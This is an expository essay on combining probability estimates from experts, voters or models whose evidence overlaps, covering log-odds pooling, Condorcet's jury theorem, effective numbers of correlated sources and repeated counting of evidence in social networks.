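# Estimating a hidden state from experts or voters who have already influenced each other

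## The estimation problem and the independence assumption

Opinion pooling combines several people's beliefs about a matter of fact into one estimate. A climate panel does this when it gives a government a single probability, as does a firm that averages election polls or a program that combines several language models' answers to one question. Most mathematical models of pooling assume that each belief adds separate evidence. That assumption fails when people read the same newspaper and talk to the same neighbours, and an aggregator (whoever combines the beliefs) who ignores this will usually be more confident than the evidence warrants.

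Suppose a pollster wants to know whether the mayor of a small town is ahead of her challenger. The pollster can reach only a handful of voters, in a town where everyone talks, and asks each of them how likely it is that the mayor is leading. Whether she is leading is the hidden state, the fact that the aggregator (here, the pollster) wants to know but cannot observe. Each voter who answers is a source, and an expert, a published poll or a language model could also be one. One voter has a sister in the challenger's office, who told him that donations have dried up, and he has not told anyone else. His information is a private signal, meaning evidence that one source has and the others lack. Everyone has read Thursday's article about the mayor's half-empty rally, so the article is shared information. The pollster also needs a prior, the probability that the mayor is leading before any of this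 evidence comes in. With two candidates and nothing else to go on, the prior is 50%, which is called an even prior.

The arithmetic is easiest in log odds. The odds for a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 80% gives odds of 4 to 1. The log odds are the logarithm of that ratio, which is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below. Under Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, evidence that is three times as likely if the mayor leads as if she trails multiplies the odds by three, whatever they were before. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so the contributions of separate pieces of evidence add up.

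### Independence given the true state

If five voters in a row tell a pollster that the mayor is ahead, their agreement doesn't prove that they influenced each other. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, illustrate this with two competent jurors. If the first thinks the defendant is guilty, guilt becomes more probable, and so the second is more likely to think so too, even if the two have never met. Their opinions correlate because each depends on whether the defendant is in fact guilty.

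Two voters who work independently and are each right 80% of the time, whichever of the two possible states is true, will agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 plus 0.2 × 0.2). Two people tossing coins would agree 50% of the time. If the two voters are instead each right 99% of the time, they will agree 98% of the time, which is hard to tell from copying.

What pooling needs is independence given the state. Once the truth is fixed, one source's answer must carry no further information about another's:

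P(both say "ahead" | state) = P(first says "ahead" | state) × P(second says "ahead" | state)

and likewise for every other combination of answers. The two 80% voters pass. If the mayor really is leading, the second says so with probability 80% whatever the first said. The place to look for trouble is therefore in the errors. These two should be wrong together 4% of the time, and a pair that is wrong together 15% of the time has something in common besides the truth. Unfortunately the check takes a record of past questions with known answers, and the pollster has one election that nobody has counted yet.

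Independence given the state can fail without any contact between the sources. In another of Dietrich and Spiekermann's examples, sunny weather makes jurors think better of the defendant. Even given that the defendant is innocent, one juror's "innocent" makes it more likely that the sun was out, and therefore that the next juror says "innocent" too. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that independence given the state holds when no opinion causes another and the state is the opinions' only common cause. They call these conditions "quite special", and the pollster's town meets neither.

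Fixing the state can even create dependence between opinions. Suppose two agents each watch one suspect, and the suspects will meet only if both leave home at noon. The agents' opinions start out independent. But given that the suspects did not meet, one agent's belief that they would suggests that his suspect went out, and so that the other stayed in. This happens because the state results from what the agents separately observe.

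### Averaging probabilities and adding log odds

Linear pooling averages the probabilities. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) gives the example of three climate experts who put the chance of an event at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. With equal weights, their linear pool is 0.5. Logarithmic pooling usually averages the log odds instead, then converts the result back into a probability. The two methods can give very different results when one source is nearly certain. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), reports of 0.1% and 50% have a logarithmic pool of about 3%, while the linear pool is about 25%.

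An aggregator can also add the log odds without dividing by the number of sources, which is the same as multiplying the odds. Dietrich and List treat this as a separate rule called multiplicative pooling.

To see when adding is right, write L₀ for the log odds of the prior and L₁ to Lₙ for the log odds that n sources report. Each report is the prior plus the weight of that source's own signal, so the signal is worth Lᵢ − L₀. If the signals are independent given the state, their weights add, and the prior belongs in the total once:

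L = L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ − (n − 1)L₀

With an even prior, L₀ is zero, so the last term vanishes and the plain sum is correct. With any other prior, the plain sum counts the prior n times. This is the simplest form of double counting, since the prior is information the experts share. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) gives an example in which the prior is 80% (odds of 4) and two experts each report 8/9 (odds of 8). Each expert's own signal has only doubled the odds, so the correct combined odds are 4 × 2 × 2 = 16, or 94.1%. Multiplying the reports gives odds of 64, or 98.5%, because it counts the prior twice.

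Dietrich and List find that averaging log odds suits sources who have all used the same information, and adding log odds suits sources whose information is private. Suppose three sources all read a news item that raises each one's log odds by 1. The combined log odds should also rise by 1. The average does, but the sum rises by 3. If only one source reads the item, the combined log odds should still rise by 1, but now the sum rises by 1 and the average by only a third. Naive pooling is when the pollster adds log odds without checking which situation applies, and so combines beliefs as if each rested on separate evidence.

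The linear pool is also useful, though for problems less like the pollster's. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, give the example of a question about "Cambridge", which might mean the English city or the one in Massachusetts. If the claim has a 30% chance of being true on one reading and 80% on the other, and the readings are equally likely, its overall probability is the plain average, 55%. Averaging works here because the two numbers describe alternative cases. When two voters judge the same race, they offer evidence about one case, and averaging understates how much separate pieces of evidence reinforce each other.

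### Three forecasters who all report 70%

Three forecasters start from an even prior, and each reports a 70% chance that the mayor is ahead. That is odds of 7 to 3, or log odds of 0.847. The aggregator's conclusion should depend on how the forecasters arrived at their reports.

| Evidence behind the three reports | Total log odds | Correct pooled probability |
|---|---|---|
| All three used the same evidence | 0.847 | 70% |
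| Half of each one's log odds comes from common evidence | 0.424 + 3 × 0.424 = 1.695 | about 84.5% |
| Each used separate evidence | 3 × 0.847 = 2.542 | about 92.7% |

In the middle row, the common half counts once and the three private halves count separately. The odds rise from a little over 2 to 1 in the top row to nearly 13 to 1 in the bottom row, although the aggregator sees the same three reports of 70% in every row. A formula that takes only the reports as input must return the same number in all three cases, so it is wrong in at least two of them. To get the right answer in each case, the aggregator also needs to know where the reports came from.

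Chen and colleagues score a pooling rule by its regret, the squared error it adds beyond that of an ideal observer who knows the whole set-up and sees every signal. With two experts and no limit on how their evidence may be related, no rule can guarantee a regret below 0.25, and always answering 50%, whatever the experts report, already guarantees 0.25. If the experts' signals are independent given the state, a weighted sum of log odds guarantees a regret of at most about 0.026. These are worst cases, and a real pollster will rarely face the most damaging correlation. Still, the guarantee comes almost entirely from the independence assumption rather than from the reports.

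Knowing which experts hold which evidence does help. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes a condition, due to Babichenko and Garber, that applies when the prior is even and the signals are independent given the state, with each signal known to some subset of the experts. A weighted sum of the experts' log odds is optimal if, for every signal, the weights of the experts who know it add up to one. If there are three signals and each is known to exactly two of three forecasters, giving every forecaster a weight of one half satisfies the condition. No weights satisfy it in the middle row of the table, because each forecaster's private signal requires a weight of one, and the common evidence is then counted three times. The 84.5% figure could be calculated only because the example stipulated how large the common part was.

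A pollster who only wants to predict the winner has an easier task. Tammet and colleagues prove that for two reports, averaging the probabilities, averaging the log odds and adding the log odds always give probabilities on the same side of 50%. With three reports, the methods can disagree. For example, 1%, 80% and 80% average to 54%, but averaging their log odds gives 35%.

### Three causes of dependence

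Common evidence is the most familiar cause of dependence between answers. If everyone in town has read about the same half-empty rally, the report influences all their answers, even when they answer separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns against the "tempting mistake" of thinking that votes are statistically independent because nobody's vote affects anybody else's. A secret ballot keeps votes from affecting each other without making them statistically independent.

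Sources can also influence each other. Suppose the man with the well-placed sister tells his neighbour about the donations, and the neighbour shifts her estimate. If the pollster asks both, the same fact arrives twice, with nothing to mark the second arrival as a repeat (signal-processing researchers call this "data incest"). The neighbour's answer is probably better because she now knows more, but it adds less to his than it would have if they hadn't talked.

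Sources can also share a flawed method, even when they share no evidence. Suppose every voter judges the race by counting yard signs, each on a different street, and the mayor's supporters are more likely to put up signs. The voters' observations are separate, but the method biases all of them toward the mayor. Removing duplicate evidence will not help, since there is none. Asking more people will not help either, because a larger sample averages out random variation between streets but not the shared bias. The aggregator has to correct the method or find sources who use a different one.

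All three causes make a group's effective number of sources smaller than its headcount. This effective number is how many independent sources would carry as much information as the group. The causes have different remedies, but measuring the correlation between answers is not enough to identify which cause produced it.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for trusting numbers comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher. In 1785 he considered a group that decides by majority between two alternatives, one of them correct. The modern form of his theorem assumes that every voter has the same probability p of being right, that p is above one half, and that whether one voter is right is independent of whether the others are. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group (taking odd sizes, to avoid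 ties) and approaches certainty. If p is 60%, the majority is right about 65% of the time in a group of three, 75% in a group of eleven, and 98% in a group of 101.

When p exceeds one half, larger groups are more likely to be right. Adding two voters to an odd-sized group can change the outcome only if the existing majority is a single vote and both newcomers vote against it. They are p/(1 − p) times as likely to correct a wrong majority as to overturn a right one, and this ratio is greater than one. As the group grows, the law of large numbers brings the share of correct votes towards p, which is more than half, so the probability of a correct majority approaches one.

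Majority voting is also a form of adding log odds. If the prior is even and the voters are independent given the state and all equally reliable in either state, each vote shifts the log odds by the same amount, up or down, so only the size of the lead matters. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a lead of five votes gives odds of about 7.6 to 1 that the majority is right, whether the count was 5 to 0 or 53 to 48.

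The independence premise is hard to defend even when voters never speak to each other. Their votes become independent if we condition on everything that influences several of them, such as the article, the weather and shared habits of thought. But in some of the resulting cases the article was misleading, so each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, and the competence premise fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the "fundamental tension" between independence and competence. Dietrich and Spiekermann offer a theorem that allows for such cases. In its simplest version, voters are right with probability p on easy problems and 1 − p on hard ones, and the accuracy of a growing majority approaches the share of problems that are easy. If the evidence circulating in the town points the right way four times in five, polling more voters cannot raise the majority's accuracy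 above 80%.

Influence between voters can lower the accuracy that a majority approaches as the group grows. In a model by Boland, Proschan and Tong, each voter copies an opinion leader with some fixed probability and otherwise judges alone. If everyone, including the leader, is right 60% of the time when judging alone, then a voter who copies with probability r is right with probability 0.6 × (1 − r) when the leader is wrong. This drops below one half once r exceeds one sixth. The majority of a very large group then almost always agrees with the leader, so it is right about 60% of the time.

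## How many independent opinions a correlated group is worth

Copying an opinion leader is an extreme form of dependence, but much weaker correlation between errors also limits how many independent opinions a large group is worth. This limit has a simple formula when all sources are equally accurate and equally correlated.

Suppose the pollster asks each source for the mayor's lead in percentage points. Each answer is the true lead plus an error. The errors have mean zero and variance σ², and any two of them have correlation r. This correlation excludes the agreement that comes from everyone estimating the same true lead.

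The pollster averages n answers. The variance of a sum is the total of all the variances and covariances of its terms. Here there are n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ² (counting each pair twice), and dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n²:

Var(mean) = [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)r] / n

The average of m independent sources would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of sources:

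m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

With r = 0.2, ten sources are worth 3.6 independent ones and a hundred are worth 4.8. No number of sources is worth more than 5, because the formula approaches 1/r as n grows.

| Correlation between errors | 2 sources | 10 sources | 100 sources | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
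| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The limit comes from the error that the sources share. Each source's error is the sum of a common part with variance rσ² and a private part with variance (1 − r)σ². Averaging n sources divides the private part's variance by n but leaves the common part unchanged, so once the private errors have mostly cancelled, another source adds almost nothing. At r = 0.2, the second source raises the effective number by 0.67, the fifth by 0.28, the tenth by 0.11 and the twentieth by less than 0.04.

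The formula comes from Clemen and Winkler, who call the upper bounds "remarkably low" in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). Polls of the same election also share errors, and so do language models. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) cites a study titled "Nine judges, two effective votes". Nine sources are worth two independent ones when r is about 0.44.

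The effective number m can also be used to pool probabilities. If the prior is even and each source's evidence is a normally distributed measurement, with the same variances and correlations whichever candidate is ahead, the correct pooled log odds are m times the average of the reported log odds. This amounts to adding the log odds when r is zero, because m then equals n, and averaging them when r is one, because m is then one.

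If the three forecasters who all report 70% have half of their evidence in common, then r = 0.5 and they are worth 1.5 independent forecasters, which gives log odds of 1.27, or 78%. The earlier calculation for half-common evidence gave about 84.5% because the aggregator knew that the common evidence had contributed exactly half of each forecaster's log odds. An aggregator who knows only the correlation has to infer that share from the reports. When all three reports are high, the common evidence was probably unusually favourable and probably accounts for more than half of each report.

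### Unequal sources and negative weights

When some sources are more accurate than others, the plain average is usually no longer the best estimate. Winkler (1981), in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, developed a model that combines several sources into one distribution and allows their errors to be dependent. The model's tractable case assumes that the errors are jointly normal, as Clemen and Winkler also do. The aggregator also needs the covariance matrix, which contains each source's error variance and the covariance between each pair of errors.

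If the errors have mean zero and the aggregator has no other information about the lead, the best estimate is a weighted average. Write Σ for the covariance matrix and **1** for a column of ones. The weights and the variance of the resulting estimate are:

w = Σ⁻¹**1** / (**1**ᵀΣ⁻¹**1**)  and  variance = 1 / (**1**ᵀΣ⁻¹**1**)

In words, invert the matrix, add up each row, and scale the row totals so that they sum to one. For two sources with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the first source's weight is

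w₁ = (σ₂² − rσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

and the second gets the remainder. Let the standard deviations be 1 and 2 and the correlation 0.8. The first weight is (4 − 1.6)/(1 + 4 − 3.2), which is 4/3, so the second is −1/3. If the first source puts the mayor's lead at 4 points and the second puts it at 7, the best estimate is 3 points, lower than either.

The second source's weight is negative because that source tends to exaggerate the first's error. When the first is one point too high, the second is on average 1.6 points too high. A second answer above the first therefore suggests that the first is too high, and the negative weight corrects for this by lowering the estimate. The combined estimate has variance 0.8, compared with 1 for the better source alone.

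The less accurate source gets a negative weight whenever r exceeds σ₁/σ₂, which is 0.5 here. At exactly 0.5 it gets no weight, and above 0.5 it becomes more useful as the correlation increases. The variance of the combined estimate is 0.8 both when r is zero and when r is 0.8, and it falls to about 0.33 when r is 0.95. Positive correlation therefore isn't always harmful, though it always is between equally accurate sources, because neither source's answer then reveals the direction of the other's error.

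### Experts who share data

*Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987) studies experts whose opinions are dependent because they share information. Some of its examples use normally distributed data and others use yes-or-no outcomes. Clemen reports "surprising general insights" into how the dependence affects the aggregator's conclusion. Even a very simple example with normally distributed data gives weights that few people would guess.

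Suppose two canvassers each report the average of a set of equally noisy interviews. They share 40 interviews, and the first has 10 private ones while the second has 30, for totals of 50 and 70. Weighting by sample size would give them 42% and 58%. The optimal weights are 25% and 75%, because with two such averages the weights are proportional to the number of private interviews, however many are shared. If the first canvasser also had all of the second's interviews, the second would get no weight.

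Neither canvasser can get a negative weight here. That takes a source that handles the common evidence badly, for example by overreacting to it.

The canvassers have 80 different interviews between them, but the best combination of their two averages is worth only about 74. The pollster loses the equivalent of six interviews because the average of the 40 shared interviews can't be worked out from the two averages alone. If the canvassers also reported that average, the pollster could use all the information in the 80 interviews.

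### Votes that depend on the same evidence

A shared source of evidence limits votes in much the same way. Suppose everyone in town relies on one newspaper article about the race. The article is sound with probability 0.8, in which case each voter has a 70% chance of naming the true leader. Otherwise it is misleading, and each voter has a 30% chance. Given the article's quality, the voters judge independently.

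A single voter is right 62% of the time. A majority of three is right 67% of the time, and a majority of eleven 75%. Larger majorities approach but cannot exceed 80%, because the article itself points the right way only 80% of the time. Adding voters only helps the pollster find out what the article led people to believe.

Correlation distorts the pollster's confidence much more than it reduces accuracy. Suppose that 70 of 101 voters say the mayor is ahead, and that the prior odds are even. A pollster who treats the voters as independent, each right 62% of the time, multiplies the odds by 0.62/0.38 for every vote of the 39-vote lead and gets nearly 200 million to 1. The correct odds are about 4 to 1. Either the article is sound and the mayor is ahead, or it is misleading and she is behind. The count is equally likely in both cases, and the first case was four times as likely to begin with.

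Yet the correlation between any two voters being right is only about 0.11. Someone comparing two voters' records could easily miss it.

In *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, Dietrich and List argue that jurors in a courtroom always respond to a shared body of evidence, as do the members of many expert panels. The truth affects their votes only through that evidence.

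Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, prove the general version of their theorem on easy and hard problems. Voters' accuracy may vary from problem to problem, provided that for every ε > 0, accuracy of ½ + ε is at least as likely as ½ − ε. Majorities are then more reliable in larger groups, and as the group grows, their accuracy approaches the share of easy problems plus half the share on which voters are right exactly 50% of the time.

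The newspaper example satisfies the condition, since accuracy of 70% is more likely than 30%. In 2011 slides for an earlier version of the paper, Dietrich and Spiekermann give an example that does not. Economists face easy and difficult problems equally often, and are right 99% of the time on the easy ones and 49% on the difficult ones. One economist is right 74% of the time, but the majority of a very large group is right only half the time, because it is always wrong on the difficult problems. Accuracy declines slowly as the group grows, so the majority of 101 economists would still be right about 71% of the time, and the majority of 1,001 about 63%.

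When most experts are right on some questions and wrong on others, a medium-sized group can do best. Galesic, a researcher quoted by the Santa Fe Institute, explains that smaller groups are noisier samples of all the experts, so they are sometimes right by chance when most experts are wrong. If voters are right 70% of the time on four questions in five and 45% of the time on the fifth, a majority of 25 is right about 85% of the time, while a very large majority is right 80% of the time. To choose the best group size, though, an organisation would need to know how hard its difficult questions are.

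### What pairwise correlations can guarantee

The theorem of Dietrich and Spiekermann requires knowing what the common causes are and how often they mislead. A pollster may know only how strongly pairs of voters correlate. Ladha proved in 1992 that this is enough to guarantee a minimum accuracy for the majority. As Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, state the result:

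P(majority is right) ≥ d² / (d² + V)

Here d is the expected number of correct votes minus half the number of voters, and V is the variance of the number of correct votes, which includes all the pairwise covariances. A majority can be wrong only if the number of correct votes falls at least d below its expected value. By Cantelli's inequality (the one-sided version of Chebyshev's), the chance of such a shortfall is at most V/(d² + V).

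If every voter is right with probability p and every pair has correlation r, dividing through by n² turns the bound into

(p − ½)² / [(p − ½)² + p(1 − p)/m]

where m is the effective number of sources. The guarantee therefore depends on the size of the electorate only through its effective size. If correlation shrinks fast enough for m to grow without limit, the majority's accuracy approaches certainty.

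The bound can be very loose. For a large electorate in the newspaper example it guarantees only 36%, when the true figure is 80%.

Negative correlation helps, because one voter's mistake makes another's less likely. In an extreme case from Arrhenius and Markström, a randomly chosen bare majority votes correctly each time and everyone else votes incorrectly. With 101 voters, each is right only 50.5% of the time and any two have a correlation of −0.01, but the majority is never wrong. Arrhenius and Markström write that Ladha's bound goes to zero in this case as the group grows, which seems to be a slip. The number of correct votes never varies, so V is zero and the bound is one.

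Pairwise correlations don't determine how accurate a majority is, as Braha and de Aguiar note when reviewing Kaniovski's work in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026). Suppose three voters are each right 60% of the time, with zero correlation between every pair. If they are fully independent, the majority is right 64.8% of the time. But if all three are right 12% of the time, exactly two are right 72% of the time, and all three are wrong 16% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time, even though the individual accuracies and pairwise correlations are unchanged. Another arrangement with the same accuracies and correlations gives 52%, which is worse than asking one voter. These cases differ in how often each combination of three votes occurs, which can't be detected by comparing voters two at a time.

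The value of a very large group depends mostly on whether the correlation is local. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proves that large groups still converge on the truth if voters meet some mild conditions on competence and the average covariance between them becomes small as the population grows. Suppose a town has 1,000 voters in households of five, with a correlation of 0.5 inside each household and none between households. The voters are worth about 333 independent ones. Doubling the number of households doubles the effective number, so the loss stays at two thirds. A newspaper that everyone reads puts a ceiling on the effective number, so the fraction lost keeps growing with the sample.

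Braha and de Aguiar simulated voters who repeatedly copied or opposed the people they met, while a few committed leaders never changed their minds. Votes were more correlated and majorities less accurate in networks dominated by a few highly connected people than in networks where people mainly dealt with their neighbours.

### Estimating the correlation

All of these calculations depend on a correlation that the aggregator rarely knows. Winkler found that the combined distribution is "quite sensitive to the degree of dependence", and past cases are usually scarce. Ten sources have 55 variances and covariances to estimate, but a town that votes every four years provides only 20 elections in 80 years. If two sources' errors have a correlation of 0.5 over 20 past cases, a 95% confidence interval for the true correlation runs from about 0.07 to 0.77. If every pair in a group shared the same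 correlation, the group, however large, could be worth at most 1.3 independent sources at the top of that range and more than 13 at the bottom.

The correlation between the answers themselves is easier to measure, but it is a different quantity. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu describe thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine whose forecasts of its annual page sales had a mean correlation of 0.60. They also list correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling, and conclude that consulting many experts is often not worthwhile.

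The effective-number formula needs the correlation between forecasters' errors, which can differ from the correlation between their forecasts. Putting 0.60, the correlation between forecasts, into the formula would make the thirteen *Time* forecasters worth 1.6 independent opinions. But if each forecast were the truth plus an independent error, and the truth accounted for 60% of the variance, the forecasts would have the same correlation and the forecasters would be worth thirteen independent opinions. A low correlation between answers is no better a guide. In Broomell and Budescu's model, where judges combine the same cues, adding random error to the judgments makes them less correlated.

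When there are no usable data, the aggregator can ask people to estimate the correlation. In *Assessing dependence*, Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000) compared six ways of asking people how strongly two quantities are related, and found that asking directly for a correlation was the most accurate.

Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, compared expert forecasts with the true values once these were known. The percentage errors had very fat tails, meaning that enormous errors were much more common than the normal model allows. A single such error can dominate an average, or a covariance estimated from a few cases. Cooke also found that agreement among experts did not predict how well their panel performed, so an aggregator cannot take close agreement as a sign of quality.

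The usual response to these problems is to use equal weights instead of estimating optimal ones. Equal weights are optimal for any r if the sources are equally accurate and equally correlated, but they can be poor otherwise. In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 2, a plain average has variance 2.05 when the correlation is 0.8, compared with 1 for the first source alone. Using estimated optimal weights is also risky. If the pollster estimates a correlation of 0.8 and is right, weights of 4/3 and −1/3 reduce the variance from 1 to 0.8, but if the true correlation is 0.2, they increase it to 1.87.

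In shrinkage, the aggregator mixes the estimated covariance matrix with a simple one that treats all sources alike, and relies more on the simple one when there are fewer past cases. This pulls the weights towards equality. Forbidding negative weights is a cruder method, but it also limits the harm from estimation errors. In the two-source example, it drops the second source, which leaves a variance of 1 whatever the true correlation is.

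Equal weights let the pollster estimate the mayor's lead without knowing r, but the pollster still needs r to judge how far to trust the estimate. With ten equally accurate sources, the variance of their average is almost five times as large when r is 0.77 as when it is 0.07. When the sources report probabilities, the pooled answer itself depends on r, which determines how far to move from averaging log odds towards adding them. In the normal model, three reports of 70% give a pooled probability of 90% when r is 0.07 and 73% when r is 0.77.

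## How exchanging views makes the same evidence count several times

A pollster can learn little from past errors about how strongly a small group of sources depend on each other, but can work out part of the dependence by knowing who talked to whom. The pollster can draw each voter as a point, with an arrow from one voter to another if the first one's belief reached the second before the second formed her own. The arrows never form a loop, because each runs from an earlier belief to a later one. A voter who speaks up, hears a reply and changes her mind appears as two points, one for each belief she has held.

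*Online Reputation and Polling Systems* (Krishnamurthy and Hoiles, 2015) uses graphs of this kind for online reviews as well as polls. In one example, a diner rates a restaurant highly, and her rating leads a second diner to do the same. The first diner then sees the second rating and takes it as confirmation of her own.

Suppose the prior is even, and each voter adds the log odds she hears from friends to the log odds of her private signal. If those friends have all talked to the same third person, she is treating their views as independent when they aren't, and so counts that person's evidence more than once before any pollster asks for her view.

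### Counting the paths between two people

Alice tells Bob and Carol whether she thinks the mayor is ahead, and they both then tell Dan what they think. Alice, Bob and Carol each have a private signal that is right 80% of the time, and Dan has none. Each signal moves the log odds that the mayor is ahead up or down by log 4, which is one unit in the table. Alice's signal is yes, and Bob's and Carol's are no.

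| Person | Private signal | Total heard from friends | Belief (units) | Belief (probability) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | +1 | none | +1 | 80% |
| Bob | −1 | +1 | 0 | 50% |
| Carol | −1 | +1 | 0 | 50% |
| Dan | none | 0 | 0 | 50% |

Dan arrives at 50%, but the correct estimate is 20%, because one yes and two noes add up to −1. He counted Alice's yes twice, once through Bob and once through Carol, so it cancelled both of their noes.

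For larger networks, put the arrows into a matrix A, with a 1 in row i and column j if j's belief reached i, and a 0 otherwise. Write L for the column of everyone's beliefs and s for the column of their private signals, both in log odds. Then

L = s + AL, so L = (I − A)⁻¹s

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse equals I + A + A² + A³ + …, and the series stops because a graph without loops has a longest path. Each entry of A² counts the paths of two arrows between a pair of people, each entry of A³ counts the paths of three arrows, and so on. The weight of one person's signal in another's belief is therefore the total number of paths from the first to the second. Dan's row of the inverse is 2, 1, 1, 1, with the 2 for Alice. Dasaratha and He (2017), in *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning*, prove this result for people who wrongly assume that everyone they hear from has used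 only private information.

Dan's mistake makes him somewhat less accurate and a good deal too confident. Over many such questions, he would lean the right way about 85% of the time (counting a 50% answer as half right), compared with 90% if he pooled the three signals correctly. When Alice and one of the others have a yes signal and the third has a no, Dan reports 94%, but the evidence supports only 80%.

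A pollster who asks all four people and adds their log odds gets +1 unit, or 80%, when the evidence supports only 20%. Alice's signal counts five times: once in her own answer, once each in Bob's and Carol's, and twice in Dan's. Bob's and Carol's signals count only twice each.

With all four answers and the graph, the pollster could undo this by subtracting from each person's belief what that person had heard. Dan's answer alone is not enough, because he would also have said 50% if all three signals had been reversed. Knowing that Bob and Carol had both talked to Alice would not have helped Dan, because their two reports of 50% fit either set of signals equally well. He would have had to hear from Alice herself to tell which set was right.

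### Why the first to speak count most

Repetition grows quickly when everyone hears everyone who spoke before. Suppose voters at a town meeting state their beliefs one at a time, and each voter's belief is the sum of all the earlier beliefs and a private signal. The first voter's signal counts once in the second voter's belief, twice in the third's, and four times in the fourth's, doubling with each new voter. The tenth voter's belief adds up 512 signals, but only ten of them are distinct, and 256 are copies of the first voter's.

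Dasaratha and He define a person's influence on a later belief as that person's share of the paths leading to it. At the town meeting, the first voter's influence on every belief from the third onwards is one half. The second voter's influence on later beliefs is a quarter, the third's is an eighth, and so on.

If all signals are equally accurate, a belief that weights them unequally is as reliable as 1/Σw² independent signals, where the w are the shares. With shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, this number is three. The hundredth voter's belief is therefore no more reliable than the pooled evidence of three independent voters, even though her log odds imply near certainty.

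Voters would be less likely to settle on the wrong answer if they had fewer conversations. In the version that Dasaratha and He solve exactly, each voter multiplies each earlier belief by a weight q between 0 and 1, which approximates a network where each voter hears each earlier one with probability q. If the signals are normally distributed and a person judging alone is right 84% of the time, the chance that everyone eventually becomes certain of the wrong answer is Φ(−√((q + 2)/q)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Lowering q from 1 to 1/4 reduces this chance from about 4% to about 0.1%, because the effective number of sources, (q + 2)/q, rises from 3 to 9.

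Dasaratha and He prove that, as long as later voters keep hearing from early ones at least indirectly, beliefs converge on the truth only if each person's influence shrinks towards zero. Almost all common models of social networks violate this condition when people speak in sequence and ignore repetition. *Limited belief propagation and contingent thinking* (2026) derives the same neglect of repetition from a broader model of limited reasoning, so the prediction doesn't depend on people following this exact adding rule.

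### Persuasion bias in repeated conversation

People who keep talking to the same friends may average what they hear instead of adding it up. If voters are estimating the mayor's lead in points, and their errors are independent, normal and equally large, averaging is best in the first round. By the second round, the friends' estimates share some of the same evidence, so averaging them in the same way counts that evidence again. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, call this failure to allow for repetition persuasion bias. They show that a person's influence on the group's opinion then depends on how well connected the person is, as well as how accurate the person is.

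When people average their opinions, some people's evidence counts for too much and other people's for too little. Averaging doesn't produce the runaway confidence of the town meeting, because the weights in an average always sum to one. *An experimental study of persuasion bias and social influence in networks* (Brandts, Giritligil and Weber, 2015) gives an example with four people. Person 1 listens only to person 4, persons 2 and 4 each listen only to persons 1 and 3, and person 3 listens to everyone else. In each round, each person takes an equally weighted average of their own current opinion and the opinions of those they listen to.

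Their estimates converge on a single number, in which the original signals of persons 1 to 4 have weights of 38%, 7%, 19% and 36%. Persons 3 and 4 have two listeners each, but person 4 has almost twice the influence because one of his listeners is person 1, whom everyone else listens to. If person 1's signal had been a lead of 10 points and everyone else's a lead of 2, the four would settle on about 5 rather than the plain average of 4.

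These weights solve a set of simple equations, in which a person's influence is the sum of their listeners' influences, each multiplied by the weight that listener gives the person. (Google's original PageRank scored web pages in a similar way, using links instead of attention.) DeMarzo and colleagues prove that the group's final estimate is the best possible one only if the network is balanced, meaning that the weights each person receives, including from themselves, add up to one. Here person 1 receives 1.42 and person 2 receives 0.58, so the group's estimate is not the best possible one.

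The four could restore the balance by changing how much weight they give their own opinions. All four signals would count equally if these weights were 20% for person 1, 80% for person 2, 40% for person 3 and zero for person 4, and each person divided the rest equally among the people they listen to. The person with the fewest listeners has to give their own opinion the most weight. *Wisdom of Crowds Through Myopic Self-Confidence Adaptation* (Como, Fagnani and Proskurnikov, 2025) studies this choice as a game. Each person wants the most accurate final estimate, but its accuracy also depends on the weights that everyone else chooses.

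A large group can come close to the truth without exact balance, which is too much to expect of a real town. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, prove that as a society grows, its members' opinions converge on the truth if and only if the influence of the most influential person shrinks to zero. If all conversation is two-way and everyone weights their contacts equally, a person's influence is proportional to their number of contacts, so the condition fails only when somebody's contacts remain a substantial share of all the contacts in the town.

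Two imaginary towns of 1,000 voters show how much the pattern of conversation matters. In both, each voter counts as one of their own contacts. In the first town, everyone talks only to the same shopkeeper, who has one third of the total influence, and the final opinion carries as much information as about 9 independent signals. In the second, half the voters have 5 contacts each and half have 15. The better-connected voters have three times as much influence as the others, but nobody has more than 0.15% of the total, and the final opinion carries as much information as 800 independent signals.

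Golub and Jackson also show that a small group can cause the same failure as a single shopkeeper. If everyone gives at least a fixed minimum of attention, even indirectly, to a group that stays small as the town grows, the town's opinion won't converge on the truth. How quickly people agree doesn't indicate whether their answer is right.

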